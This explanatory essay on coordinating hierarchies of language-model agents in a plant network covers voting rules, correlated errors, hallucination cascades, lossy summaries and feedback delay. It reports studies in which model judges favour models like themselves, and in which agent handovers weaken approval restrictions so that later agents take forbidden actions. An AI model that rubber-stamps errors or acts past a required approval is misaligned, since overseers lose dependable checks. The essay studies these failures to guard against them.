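Coordinators often check a proposal one after another instead of voting on it. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising such checks in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In their "polyarchy", one approval is enough, so a project that one unit rejects can still go to another.

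Suppose a leaf controller, its regional coordinator and the root each inspect every batch of a product. Each wrongly passes 10% of bad batches and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, independently of the others. If all three must approve, only 0.1% of bad batches get through, but the tree rejects 27.1% of good ones, because the chance that a good batch passes all three inspections is 0.9³, or 72.9%. If one approval is enough, 27.1% of bad batches get through and the tree rejects only 0.1% of good ones.

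Which is better depends on how common bad batches are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 20 batches in 1,000 are bad, a single inspector releases two of them and throws away 98 good ones. Requiring three approvals almost eliminates bad releases but wastes about 266 good batches. The two extra approvals prevent about two bad releases and waste 168 more good batches, which is only worthwhile if a bad release does at least 85 times as much harm as wasting a good batch. That may be true if a bad batch could poison people, but not if it would only taste bad.

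The pairwise relay tree uses both of these rules. A node that raises the alarm only when both messages are alarms requires two approvals, and a node that raises it when either message is an alarm requires only one. Both error rates can fall because the tree switches between the rules. A chain of command that adds another required approval after every scandal never switches, so one error rate keeps falling while the other keeps growing.

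### When many controllers are wrong together

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely in the plant network. Its leaf controllers may all run the same model, receive the same software update and rely on the same supplier's test strips. A fault in any one of these could make many controllers wrong at once, which is called a *common-cause error*.

Suppose such a fault makes all the leaf controllers wrong with probability *c*. Otherwise their errors are independent, and the root is wrong with probability *P*. The root's total error rate is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. If *c* is 1%, the pairwise tree with 16 leaves is wrong about 1.2% of the time and the star about 1.0%, so the star's sixtyfold advantage almost disappears. With 1,000 leaves the rate is still 1%, and neither more plants nor a better voting rule can reduce it.

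Agreement also becomes weaker evidence when errors share a cause. If a bad software update causes a false alarm in every plant on one day in 100, and real contamination sets off every plant's alarm on one day in 1,000, about ten out of eleven network-wide alarms are false. A coordinator that assumed the errors were independent would be almost certain that each alarm was real.

One remedy is to use different models, but the evidence suggests that language models do not fail independently. If they did, and a third of the plants ran each of three models, the majority would be wrong only when at least two models failed at once. With a 1% chance of a fault in each model, the formula for a vote of three puts the probability of that at 0.03%.

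*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

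*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A regional coordinator built on the same model as its leaf controllers may therefore approve the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages may be out of date. If the trend has continued, newer models' mistakes are more strongly correlated.

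Controllers can also become correlated by talking to one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's views and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority opinion. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it is a good reason for a coordinator to collect the leaf controllers' judgements before they see each other's.

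### Mistakes that travel down

When a coordinator makes a mistake, all the controllers below it are wrong together, as with a common-cause error. Suppose there are 1,000 plants, and each plant's leaf controller sets its own production target and independently gets it wrong on 1% of days. On a typical day about ten plants have a wrong target, and the number practically never exceeds 30. If the root sets all the targets and is also wrong on 1% of days, the average is still ten plants a day, but the errors all fall on about one day in 100, when all 1,000 plants have a wrong target. A reserve stock of 5% would cover the independent errors but be almost useless against the root's error.

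If the ten regional coordinators set the targets independently with the same error rate, at least one is wrong on about 10% of days, usually affecting 100 plants. The tree's shape therefore changes the size and frequency of failures, but not the average number of plants affected. Many small shortages are usually easier to bear than one large one, because neighbouring plants can help.

On 12 June 2025, one faulty policy change disrupted Google Cloud in all its regions. Service Control, the system that failed, checks whether a customer's request is authorised and within its quota. Each region runs its own copy, but all the copies use policies that a database distributes worldwide. According to Google's public incident report, the failure developed as follows:

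1. On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code could not handle a blank field in a policy, but no policy used during the release triggered the fault.
2. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, Google entered a policy change that contained unintended blank fields. The database copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Each region's copy of Service Control read the blank fields and crashed. It then restarted, read them again and crashed again.
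4. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within about 40 minutes they had finished switching off the faulty code, and the smaller regions began to recover first.
5. In some larger regions, so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. The region us-central1 took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

Google had released the code gradually, which is the usual protection against a bad directive. This protection failed because the fault stayed hidden until a particular policy arrived, and Google did not release policies gradually. Separate copies in each region did not help either, since they all ran the same code and read the same data.

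Google promised to distribute such data in stages, leaving time to detect problems. It also said it would redesign Service Control to "fail open", meaning that requests still go through if a check breaks. Staged distribution would suit the plant network well. If the root sends a new kind of directive to one region first and waits a day, a visible mistake affects 100 plants instead of 1,000. Failing open is more doubtful, because a broken contamination check would then let every batch through. A designer has to decide how each check should fail based on what it protects.

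Service Control is conventional software, and a simple rule that rejected policies with blank fields would have stopped the failure. A leaf controller can likewise reject a blank target, or one above its plant's capacity. Such a rule is harder to write for directives in ordinary language. "Give priority to hospitals this week" has no blank fields and exceeds no limit, but it could send a whole region's output to the wrong customers.

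### Teams of language models

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to catalogue failures in teams of language-model agents. They studied more than 200 records of runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, in a catalogue they called MAST. The kinds fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. The April 2025 version gives the groups' shares of failures as 42%, 37% and 21% in one place and 37%, 31% and 31% in another, so the shares are rough.

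Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove these failures, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. Their test was not decisive, because improving the roles and structure of one system, ChatDev, raised its success rate by up to 15.6% but left it unreliable. The catalogue is now mainly of historical interest, since its failure rates came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. It has also grown, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives its size as 1,642 records.

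Later catalogues suggest that the kinds of failure depend on how a team is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of their failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context, as a plant's controller would. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and 26 specific ones. A random sample of 50 runs revealed all the broad categories but only about 81% of the specific ones. The rarest included sharing too little information and giving in to other agents too easily. A pilot in a few plants would probably miss some of the rare failures, and a tree with 1,000 leaves would have far more opportunities to produce them.

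Failures of checking matter especially because checking is how a coordinator corrects errors from below. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the MAST categories to compare failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and two other models showed a similar gap. This does not prove that incorrect checking caused the failures, because an agent that reaches a wrong answer for some other reason and accepts it has also checked incorrectly.

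### False statements passed along a chain

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 of them at the start of a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. Successive agents turned a false figure into part of a calculation, then a sentence in a narrative, then an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72% of the false statements after the first agent but only 51% after the fourth.

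The same thing could happen in the plant network. Suppose a leaf controller reports 210 tonnes in stock when there are 120. The regional coordinator divides this by daily sales of 60 tonnes and reports 3.5 days of supply instead of two. The root then writes that the region is well supplied. Anyone in the plant could correct the leaf's figure by looking in the warehouse, but the root's statement contains no number to check.

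Singh and Pawar also compared where to place checks. With one check at the end of the chain, 58.4% of the false statements survived, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. With checks at every handover, using the same tools, 16.2% survived. Part of this benefit may come from the greater number of checks, but repeating the final check would probably not have helped much, since it removed so few false statements. The practical advice is to spend most effort on the first handover, where a report is still close to the measurement.

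A second experiment appears to contradict this one. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. In chains of three agents, the hallucination score, which measures how poorly the claims match a set of reference facts, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. The later agents therefore removed errors instead of adding to them. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents also lost some correct content.

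Differences between the set-ups could explain the results. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all earlier answers, and asked each to improve the answer. In the financial chain, each agent had a different job and built on what it received. Later agents therefore seem more likely to correct an error if they can go back to the original question and are told to revise the answer. A regional coordinator that only summarizes reports has neither advantage. Giving it access to a few raw measurements and asking it to look for mistakes would be a precaution that takes little extra work.

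### Does a coordinator contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each configuration used either a single agent or a team whose members worked independently, under an orchestrator, by debate among equals, or with both an orchestrator and debate. All configurations had the same tools and a similar total budget of text.

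People often quote this study's figures that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator only 4.4 times. These are estimates, from the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more mistakes a team makes than a single agent. The study also compares how often teams and single agents failed at the whole task, and that ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent succeeded in 46.6% of tasks, independent teams in 37.0% and teams with an orchestrator in 46.3%. By these averages, independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and orchestrated teams about 1.01 times as often.

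The independent teams also did not test majority voting, because the program that combined their answers joined them together without comparing them or counting votes. Their poor results show what happens when a tree collects reports without reconciling them, and therefore do not contradict the calculations for voting trees.

The study offers only weak evidence that error amplification explains which teams succeed. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of many factors at once, and found no significant effect of error amplification by itself (p = 0.658, where the usual threshold is below 0.05). Amplification seemed to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already handled well, but this effect was not significant after they corrected for testing many effects at once. The regression also used one amplification value for each of the five arrangements,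 regardless of task, and five values are too few to separate the effect of amplification from those of the arrangements' other differences.

The kind of task mattered far more. For teams with an orchestrator, the average success rates were:

| Task | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
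| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Independent teams did worst on the Minecraft tasks, where their performance fell by 70%. In financial analysis, sub-agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately, and the orchestrator could then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The orchestrator invented separate jobs, such as looking up a recipe that any agent could find instantly, and the team used up its budget on messages. This fits Simon's condition for a nearly decomposable system, since only the financial task had largely independent parts.

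Orchestrators caught some mistakes. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams with some form of checking. Orchestrated teams omitted relevant context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Yet they completed no more tasks overall, probably because coordination used up text that the agents needed for their own reasoning. The study may therefore underestimate what checking can achieve for a plant owner who can pay for a larger text budget.

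Most of the teams were small, with at most four agents in the main comparison and nine in a separate test, and only one coordinating level. In the plant network, a mistake by the root also passes through a regional coordinator, which could catch it or make it worse, and the study doesn't show which is more likely. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

Kim and colleagues also tested the remedy for common-cause errors, mixing different models, in 13 configurations on the web-search task. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. Since the mixed teams combined stronger and weaker models, the loss may come from the weaker models rather than from variety itself. An owner who wants protection against shared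 faults should therefore choose models of similar ability and test whether they make the same mistakes before relying on their agreement.

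## Information loss: what summaries leave out

A coordinator can choose wrongly even when every report in the tree is true, because the reports leave out something the choice depends on. This is information loss, as distinct from error, where a report is false. Suppose a region has two plants, each with a capacity of 100 tonnes a day. One can make only product A and the other only product B. Their coordinator adds the two capacities and correctly reports 200 tonnes to the root. The root orders 150 tonnes of A and 50 of B, which fits the reported total. But the region can make only 100 tonnes of A, so customers are 50 tonnes short while half of the second plant's capacity goes unused.

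Checking the report against the plants' own figures would not have revealed the problem, because the figures agree. A more capable root could not have inferred it from the report either, because the region would also have reported 200 tonnes if both plants could make either product.

### Which questions a summary can answer

Information theory puts a general limit on summaries, called the *data-processing inequality*. Let *Y* be what the coordinator wants to know, *C* the full set of reports, and *M* a summary that someone makes from *C* alone. Then

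*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I*, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, summarising can discard information about the plants but cannot create any. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a simple argument for what this means for decisions. Anyone who holds the full reports can write the summary themselves and then follow whatever rule its reader would have followed. The best decision from the full reports is therefore at least as good as the best decision from the summary.

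The size of the loss depends on the question. Suppose each of two plants is equally likely to be running or stopped, and the region reports only how many are running. A report of zero or two shows the state of both plants. A report of one, which occurs half the time, leaves out which plant is running, and that is one bit. The average loss is therefore half a bit if the root has to send a lorry to a running plant, and zero if it needs only the number. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a theorem by Ao and colleagues that defines the loss this way, as the information about *Y* that the full record adds to the message.

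If this loss is zero, the summary is a *sufficient statistic* for the question. Suppose 100 plants test the same film for contamination with equally reliable tests and independent errors. The number of alarms is sufficient because it makes no difference which plants raised them. If the tests differ in reliability, the number is no longer sufficient. Suppose one plant's test is wrong 1% of the time, two other plants' tests are wrong 40% of the time, and the prior probability of contamination is 50%. If only the reliable test gives an alarm, the probability of contamination is about 98%. If only one of the unreliable tests gives an alarm, it is about 1%. The region would report "one alarm out of three" in both cases.

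A region would do better to report the probability itself. Mézard and Montanari note in *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition* that the probability of each possible answer, given everything received, is always a sufficient statistic for that answer. A region that reports "98%" instead of a count or a yes therefore gives the root all the information its tests provide about whether the film is contaminated. But to calculate this probability, the region has to know how reliable each test is, and the figure doesn't help answer other questions, such as which plant needs new test equipment.

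The inequality might suggest that the root should read all 1,000 plants' reports itself. Tran and Kiela tested the equivalent for language models by comparing single agents with several kinds of team, under the same limit on reasoning text, on questions that require combining several facts. At every limit except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. But their argument for single agents assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, and *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't establish which is better when a task needs separate contexts or tools that work in parallel.

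Anchan and Sen describe a trade-off in which a single language-model agent becomes less reliable as its text grows, while a chain of fresh agents loses some information at each handover. They illustrate it with plausible but invented numbers for checking a ledger one transaction at a time. In their example, a single agent would get through ten transactions without a failure 84% of the time, and a chain that starts a fresh agent every five transactions would do so 85% of the time. Over 50 transactions, the figures would be about 6% and 41%.

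They then measured both effects on a real ledger task, predicted that the chain would start to do better at around ten transactions, and found that it did better at 20, 50 and 100. They tested only one model on one task, with nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossing point is untested. Still, the result shows that a lossy summary can be the better choice when the root would overlook more in the full reports than the summary leaves out.

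### Turning a total into plans that work

Factory planners have dealt with the problem of the two products since the 1970s. Arnoldo Hax and Harlan Meal designed a system that plans production first for broad product types, then for families that share a machine set-up, and finally for single items. Breaking a total down into detailed quantities is called *disaggregation*. It is consistent if the quantities add up to the planned total and respect every detailed limit.

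Summaries can hide shortages when they total stock and demand across products before subtracting one from the other. Suppose customers want 40 tonnes each of two products this week, and the region has 80 tonnes of the first in stock and none of the second. Total stock equals total demand, so a plan based on these totals would schedule no production, and customers would get none of the second product. Gabriel Bitran and Arnoldo Hax avoided this by subtracting each product's stock from its own demand before adding up the results. The requirement is then zero for the first product and 40 tonnes for the second, so the plan schedules 40 tonnes in total.

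Around 1980, Sven Axsäter studied the more general question of when a plan can use groups of products and machines in place of individual ones. A group's total tonnage is a safe basis for planning a shared resource if every product in the group uses the same amount of that resource per tonne, because the mix of products then doesn't affect how much is needed. Suppose one product needs one machine-hour per tonne, another needs three, and the root plans with the average of two. It would allow 100 hours for 50 tonnes, but if customers want 40 tonnes of the slower product and ten of the faster one, the work takes 130 hours.

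The region with two plants fails this condition completely, because a tonne of A uses only one plant and a tonne of B only the other. One remedy is to group plants by what they can make instead of where they are. Another is to report the *feasible set*, every combination of products the region can deliver. Here the set is defined by two limits, at most 100 tonnes of A and at most 100 of B, so the root can tell that 150 tonnes of A is impossible.

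A summary needs more limits when plants can make more than one product. If the region gains a third plant that can make 100 tonnes of either product, it can deliver up to 200 tonnes of A and up to 200 of B, but no more than 300 in total. Without the last limit, the root might order 200 of each. In general, there is one limit for every group of products, equal to the combined capacity of all plants that can make at least one product in the group. Two products need three limits, but ten could need 1,023, a longer list than one showing what each of the 100 plants can make.

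The coordinator can shorten the report by committing the flexible plant to one product in advance. If it chooses A, the report needs only two limits, 200 tonnes of A and 100 of B. Every order within these limits is feasible, but the root will wrongly rule out an order for 100 tonnes of A and 200 of B. This kind of report removes the risk of impossible orders but leaves a known amount of capacity unused. For a perishable good, that tradeoff is often sensible, provided the region revises its choice when demand shifts.

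### What averages hide

An average doesn't show the extremes. Suppose a region's summary gives an average of two days of stock across its 100 plants. All 100 might have two days, or 90 might have 2.2 days and ten only 0.2. In the second case, ten plants will run out before the afternoon. One more line in the summary, with the lowest value and the name of the plant, would reveal the problem.

A fault in a single plant is also hard to see in a total. Suppose each plant makes 50 tonnes a day, with random variation that has a standard deviation of five tonnes. If a fault cuts one plant's output by 15 tonnes, the drop is three times the plant's normal variation, so its leaf controller should notice quickly. In the total for 100 independent plants, the normal variation is 50 tonnes, so the same drop is less than a third of it. In the national total, the drop is less than a tenth of the normal variation.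 A controller that sees only totals can therefore miss the small, local faults that are cheapest to repair early.

Separate regional reports can also leave out how demand in different regions varies together. Suppose daily demand in each of the ten regions has a standard deviation of 100 tonnes. If the regions vary independently, the national standard deviation is 316 tonnes, and a reserve of 632 tonnes would be too small on about one day in 44 if demand follows a normal distribution. If the correlation between any two regions is 0.3, perhaps because they share the same weather, the national standard deviation is 608 tonnes and the same reserve would be too small on about one day in seven. Even if every region reports its own average and standard deviation accurately, the root cannot tell from these figures which case applies. It can estimate the correlation from a history of daily figures,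 but not if the regions send only monthly averages.

### Directives on the way down

Information can also disappear from directives. The simplest mathematical model of this is *broadcasting on trees*. The root sends a yes-or-no message to *b* children, each child passes what it received to *b* children of its own, and so on. Each link independently flips the message with probability δ. The question is whether someone who sees all the leaves of a very deep tree could guess the root's message better than chance.

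The answer depends on two opposing effects. Each link reduces the message's advantage over a coin toss by a factor of 1 − 2δ, so after *k* links the advantage has shrunk to (1 − 2δ)^*k*. Meanwhile the number of leaves grows to *b*^*k*. If the leaves were independent, the random variation in their average would shrink by a factor of √*b* per level. The ratio of signal to noise would therefore change by a factor of √*b*(1 − 2δ) per level, and the message would survive if that factor exceeded 1, or equivalently if

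*b*(1 − 2δ)² > 1

This argument is only rough, because leaves in the same branch share earlier flips and so are not independent, but the condition is exact. Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020) prove it in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* using how much information each level retains. With ten children per node, the left side is 1.6 at δ = 0.30, so some information survives at any depth. At δ = 0.35 it is 0.9, and the leaves of a very deep tree reveal nothing. The limit is at about δ = 0.342.

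The model leaves out much that matters to a plant owner. It measures how well the root's message can be recovered from all the leaves together, but each plant acts on its own copy of a directive. In the plant network with δ = 0.35, someone who compared all 1,000 copies could recover the root's message about 83% of the time, but each plant would have the right message only 54.5% of the time. The model's limit is for infinite depth, and this network would lose a lot in only two links. The model also assumes that flips are independent and that no one repeats or confirms a message. If every sender repeated each message three times and the receiver took the majority, an error rate of 35% per link would fall to 28%, which is below the limit. Repetition would not help if a coordinator had misunderstood the directive, because it would send the same wrong message three times.

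Directives usually have more than two possible values, which can help them survive. Mézard and Montanari explain that, beyond a certain noise level, the number of leaves holding each value gives no information about the root's message, although the full pattern of which leaf holds which value may still give some. Lee studies messages with a very large number of possible values in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026). Each link copies the value with probability λ and otherwise replaces it with a random one, and the message can survive if *b*λ exceeds 1. With ten children (*b* = 10), λ must exceed only 10%, compared with about 32% for a yes-or-no message.

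Two branches are unlikely to arrive at the same rare value by chance. If plants in two different regions both received a target of 4,817 tonnes, that was almost certainly the figure the root sent. Agreement on "yes" would be only weak evidence of what the root sent. Attaching a long random order number to each directive would also make chance matches unlikely, so plants in different regions could check whether they are acting on the same directive.

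Another way to preserve a message is to give each node several parents. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) showed that the message can then survive if the number of nodes per level grows with the logarithm of the depth, whereas in a tree it has to grow exponentially with depth. With logarithmic growth, a level at depth 10,000 needs only about twice as many nodes as one at depth 100. An earlier version, *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018), proves that with three randomly chosen parents and a majority vote at each node, the message survives if δ is below 1/6. Above 1/6, it is lost unless the levels grow exponentially.

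In the plant network, each plant would receive directives from three regional coordinators. If each link is wrong 10% of the time, a plant with one coordinator receives the wrong directive 18% of the time, and a plant that takes the majority of three gets the wrong one 8.6% of the time. This requires three times as many links to the plants, and it works only for directives that all regions share, because a production target that one region has worked out for one plant comes from only one source.

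### What language models leave out

The mathematical models describe messages that arrive damaged. Language models can also lose information because they rewrite a message each time they pass it on and have to decide what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this in 56 small computer worlds with hidden rules. Agents that did not know the rules almost always failed, while agents that received them in a note of at most 300 characters almost always succeeded, so a note of that length could hold enough information for the task.

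Liu compared a single agent, which played each world eight times and remembered everything, with a chain of eight agents, which each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. With four of them, the chain ended up about where the single agent had been after four games, and with the other two it did worse. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost in the notes.

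Three variations showed where the loss arose, using the ten worlds that had caused each model the most trouble:

- When each new agent received the complete record of earlier games, it did about as well as the agent that had played them all. Replacing the agent therefore cost nothing.
- When each agent played from a short note whose writer had seen the complete record, the chain recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models. It recovered only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.
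- When writers had only the previous note and their own game but could use 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5. A 300-character note written from the full record scored 3.47.

Telling the writers to list their evidence, revise the old note or keep a ledger of open questions made little difference. According to Liu, some rules become visible only when one compares several games. A writer who has seen only one game doesn't know which details will matter and leaves them out, and the next writer can't recover them. The worlds are small and artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a factory. But any coordinator that writes each weekly report from the last one could lose information in the same way. If a machine lost 1% of its output every week, no single week would show a large drop, and the coordinator would notice the decline only by comparing the original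 figures over several months.

Summaries can also lose constraints. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks in which an action required a prior step, such as a security review before sending a document outside the company. One agent correctly identified the missing approval, another wrote a handover, and a third acted on it. When the handover kept the restriction unchanged, the third agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handovers had weakened or lost the restriction, and the third agent took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When handovers left the approval for someone later to sort out, fewer of them (76.7%) weakened the restriction, but the rate of forbidden actions rose to 60.8%.

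Often the handover still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. In the plant network, a leaf controller might report that its batch must not leave before a contamination test comes back. The region might shorten this to "test result pending", which is true but leaves out that the batch must stay at the plant until then. The root might then count the batch as available.

These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of handover that might weaken a restriction, simulated the chains of compression within a single response, and told the last agent that caveats alone did not prevent it from acting. Their tests of remedies are more informative because they used the same 64 damaged handovers each time. Restoring the full description of the restriction reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.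 Leaving out only the explicit "stop" label raised them to 7.0%, whereas leaving out the reason, the person responsible or the permitted alternative did not raise them. A plant owner could therefore put every restriction in a fixed field that ordinary code copies from report to report, so that no language model can reword it.

Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it left the handovers as damaged as before. Another agent that relied on the same handover without making that check could still take a forbidden action. An owner who looks only at whether the final action was acceptable could miss the damage.

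### Passing doubt upward and asking the plants

Uncertainty disappears in much the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent that is 51% sure of a choice and one that is 99% sure may send the same message. The next agent treats the choice as settled and builds on it. In their experiments, adding a signal of uncertainty made the receiving agents less overconfident in every model tested.

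Suppose two regions each report an expected shortage of 50 tonnes, and the root has 150 tonnes in reserve. The first region's shortage is certain to be 50 tonnes, while the second's will be either zero or 100 tonnes, with equal probability. A root that receives only the two averages sends 50 tonnes to each region and releases the remaining 50 for sale. Half the time, this leaves the second region 50 tonnes short. If the second region's report had included both possibilities, the root could have held the last 50 tonnes until that region's actual shortage was known.

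Shi and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough because it leaves out why an agent is unsure and what would settle the question. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state instead. That might preserve more, but people couldn't read it, and a different model might be unable to use it. For a plant network, a more practical report would contain a range, the reason for the doubt and the measurement that would resolve it, for example "0 or 100 tonnes, depending on whether the boiler passes its inspection at noon". No experiment has yet measured how much of the benefit would remain after such a report passed through two levels of language models.

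A coordinator can also query the leaf controllers directly instead of relying on the summary. This works well for problems that affect many plants. If ten of a region's 100 plants are almost out of stock, checking 20 plants at random will find at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one plant has a fault, a sample of 20 will find it only 20% of the time. To catch rare faults reliably, each leaf controller needs to raise an alarm when its own figures leave their normal range, and the region needs to pass the alarm on without averaging it.

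Direct questions also take up some of the time the tree was supposed to save. Reading all 1,000 plants' reports takes the root 100 seconds, which is too slow to do every minute but easy once an hour. Keeping the original reports takes even less time. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the text agents normally work with and giving it to the agent that writes the next summary. The root still reads ten short reports, but each regional coordinator writes its report from the plants' own figures instead of last week's summary.

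## Delay: late reports and outdated directives

A true and complete report can still mislead a coordinator if the plant has changed since its leaf controller took the measurement. A directive can also become outdated before a plant carries it out. The *delay* of a feedback loop is the time from a measurement until the resulting correction takes effect.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the coordinators in the plant network send directives every hour. The table adds up plausible delays, in minutes, for a regional coordinator correcting a shortage in its region and for the root correcting a national one.

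| Step | Regional loop | National loop |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the measurement | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting for the slowest plant | 10 | 10 |
| Regional coordinator reads the reports | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting for the slowest region | – | 20 |
| Root computes | – | 20 |
| Regional coordinator divides the national directive | – | 15 |
| Transmission up and down | 5 | 10 |
| Plants change their output | 30 | 30 |
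| Total | 60 | 120 |

A coordinator that waits for every plant's report waits longer on average as the number of plants grows. If each report usually arrives within a minute but takes ten minutes 2% of the time, a coordinator with one plant seldom waits long. With 100 plants, at least one report is late 87% of the time, so the coordinator usually waits ten minutes. If it instead starts work once it has 95 reports, and uses the previous figures for the other plants, it waits no more than a minute about 98% of the time. But a plant may be late because it is in trouble, so the missing reports may be the ones that matter most.

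Delay is different from slow updating. A root that sends one directive a week updates slowly, but it has little delay if it uses figures from the same morning. If it sends a directive every minute using yesterday's figures, it has a delay of a day, and sending directives more often won't reduce that delay.

### How late corrections turn into swings

Let *x*(*t*) be the national shortage at hour *t*, with a surplus counted as negative. Each hour the root orders a correction of *k* times the shortage in its latest report, which is *d* hours old by the time the plants act:

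*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

With no delay, a gain *k* of 0.8 would reduce a shortage of 1,000 tonnes to 200 after one hour and 40 after two. The same gain has a very different effect with the national loop's two-hour delay. In this example, the shortage first appears at hour 0.

| Hour | Actual shortage | Shortage the root acts on | Extra output in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
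| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 4 | −600 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 5 | −1,400 | 200 | 160 |
| 6 | −1,560 | −600 | −480 |
| 7 | −1,080 | −1,400 | −1,120 |
| 8 | 40 | −1,560 | −1,248 |
| 9 | 1,288 | −1,080 | −864 |
| 10 | 2,152 | 40 | 32 |

By hour 3 the first correction has removed most of the shortage, but the root places two more orders of 800 tonnes each because its reports still show 1,000 tonnes missing. The network overshoots into a surplus of 1,560 tonnes. The root then cuts production for too long, and the next shortage is more than twice the original one, even though every figure in the reports was correct when the plants sent it.

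The deviation dies out only if *k* is above zero and below 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this limit to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994), and extends it to two quantities that affect each other.

A swing that neither grows nor shrinks shows where the limit comes from. With a delay of two hours, such a swing takes ten hours, so the shortage falls from its worst point to zero in two and a half. The correction for the worst shortage also arrives two and a half hours late on average, counting the delay and half of the hour in which the plants carry it out. It therefore has its full effect just as the shortage reaches zero, and pushes the network into an equally large surplus. A lower gain slows the swing, so the same delay is a smaller part of it and the swings shrink.

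A gain just below the limit is impractical because the swings take a long time to die out. The next table therefore also gives the highest gain that removes a sudden shortage without overshoot, and the time needed to remove at least 90% of the shortage at that gain.

| Delay in hours | Stability limit | Strongest gain without overshoot | Hours to remove 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
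| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 21 |

If each level between root and leaf adds an hour to the round trip, a deeper tree has to make weaker corrections, and each extra level lengthens recovery by much more than an hour. The price adjustments described earlier follow the same equation, so a one-round delay in replies halves the limit on the coordinator's gain.

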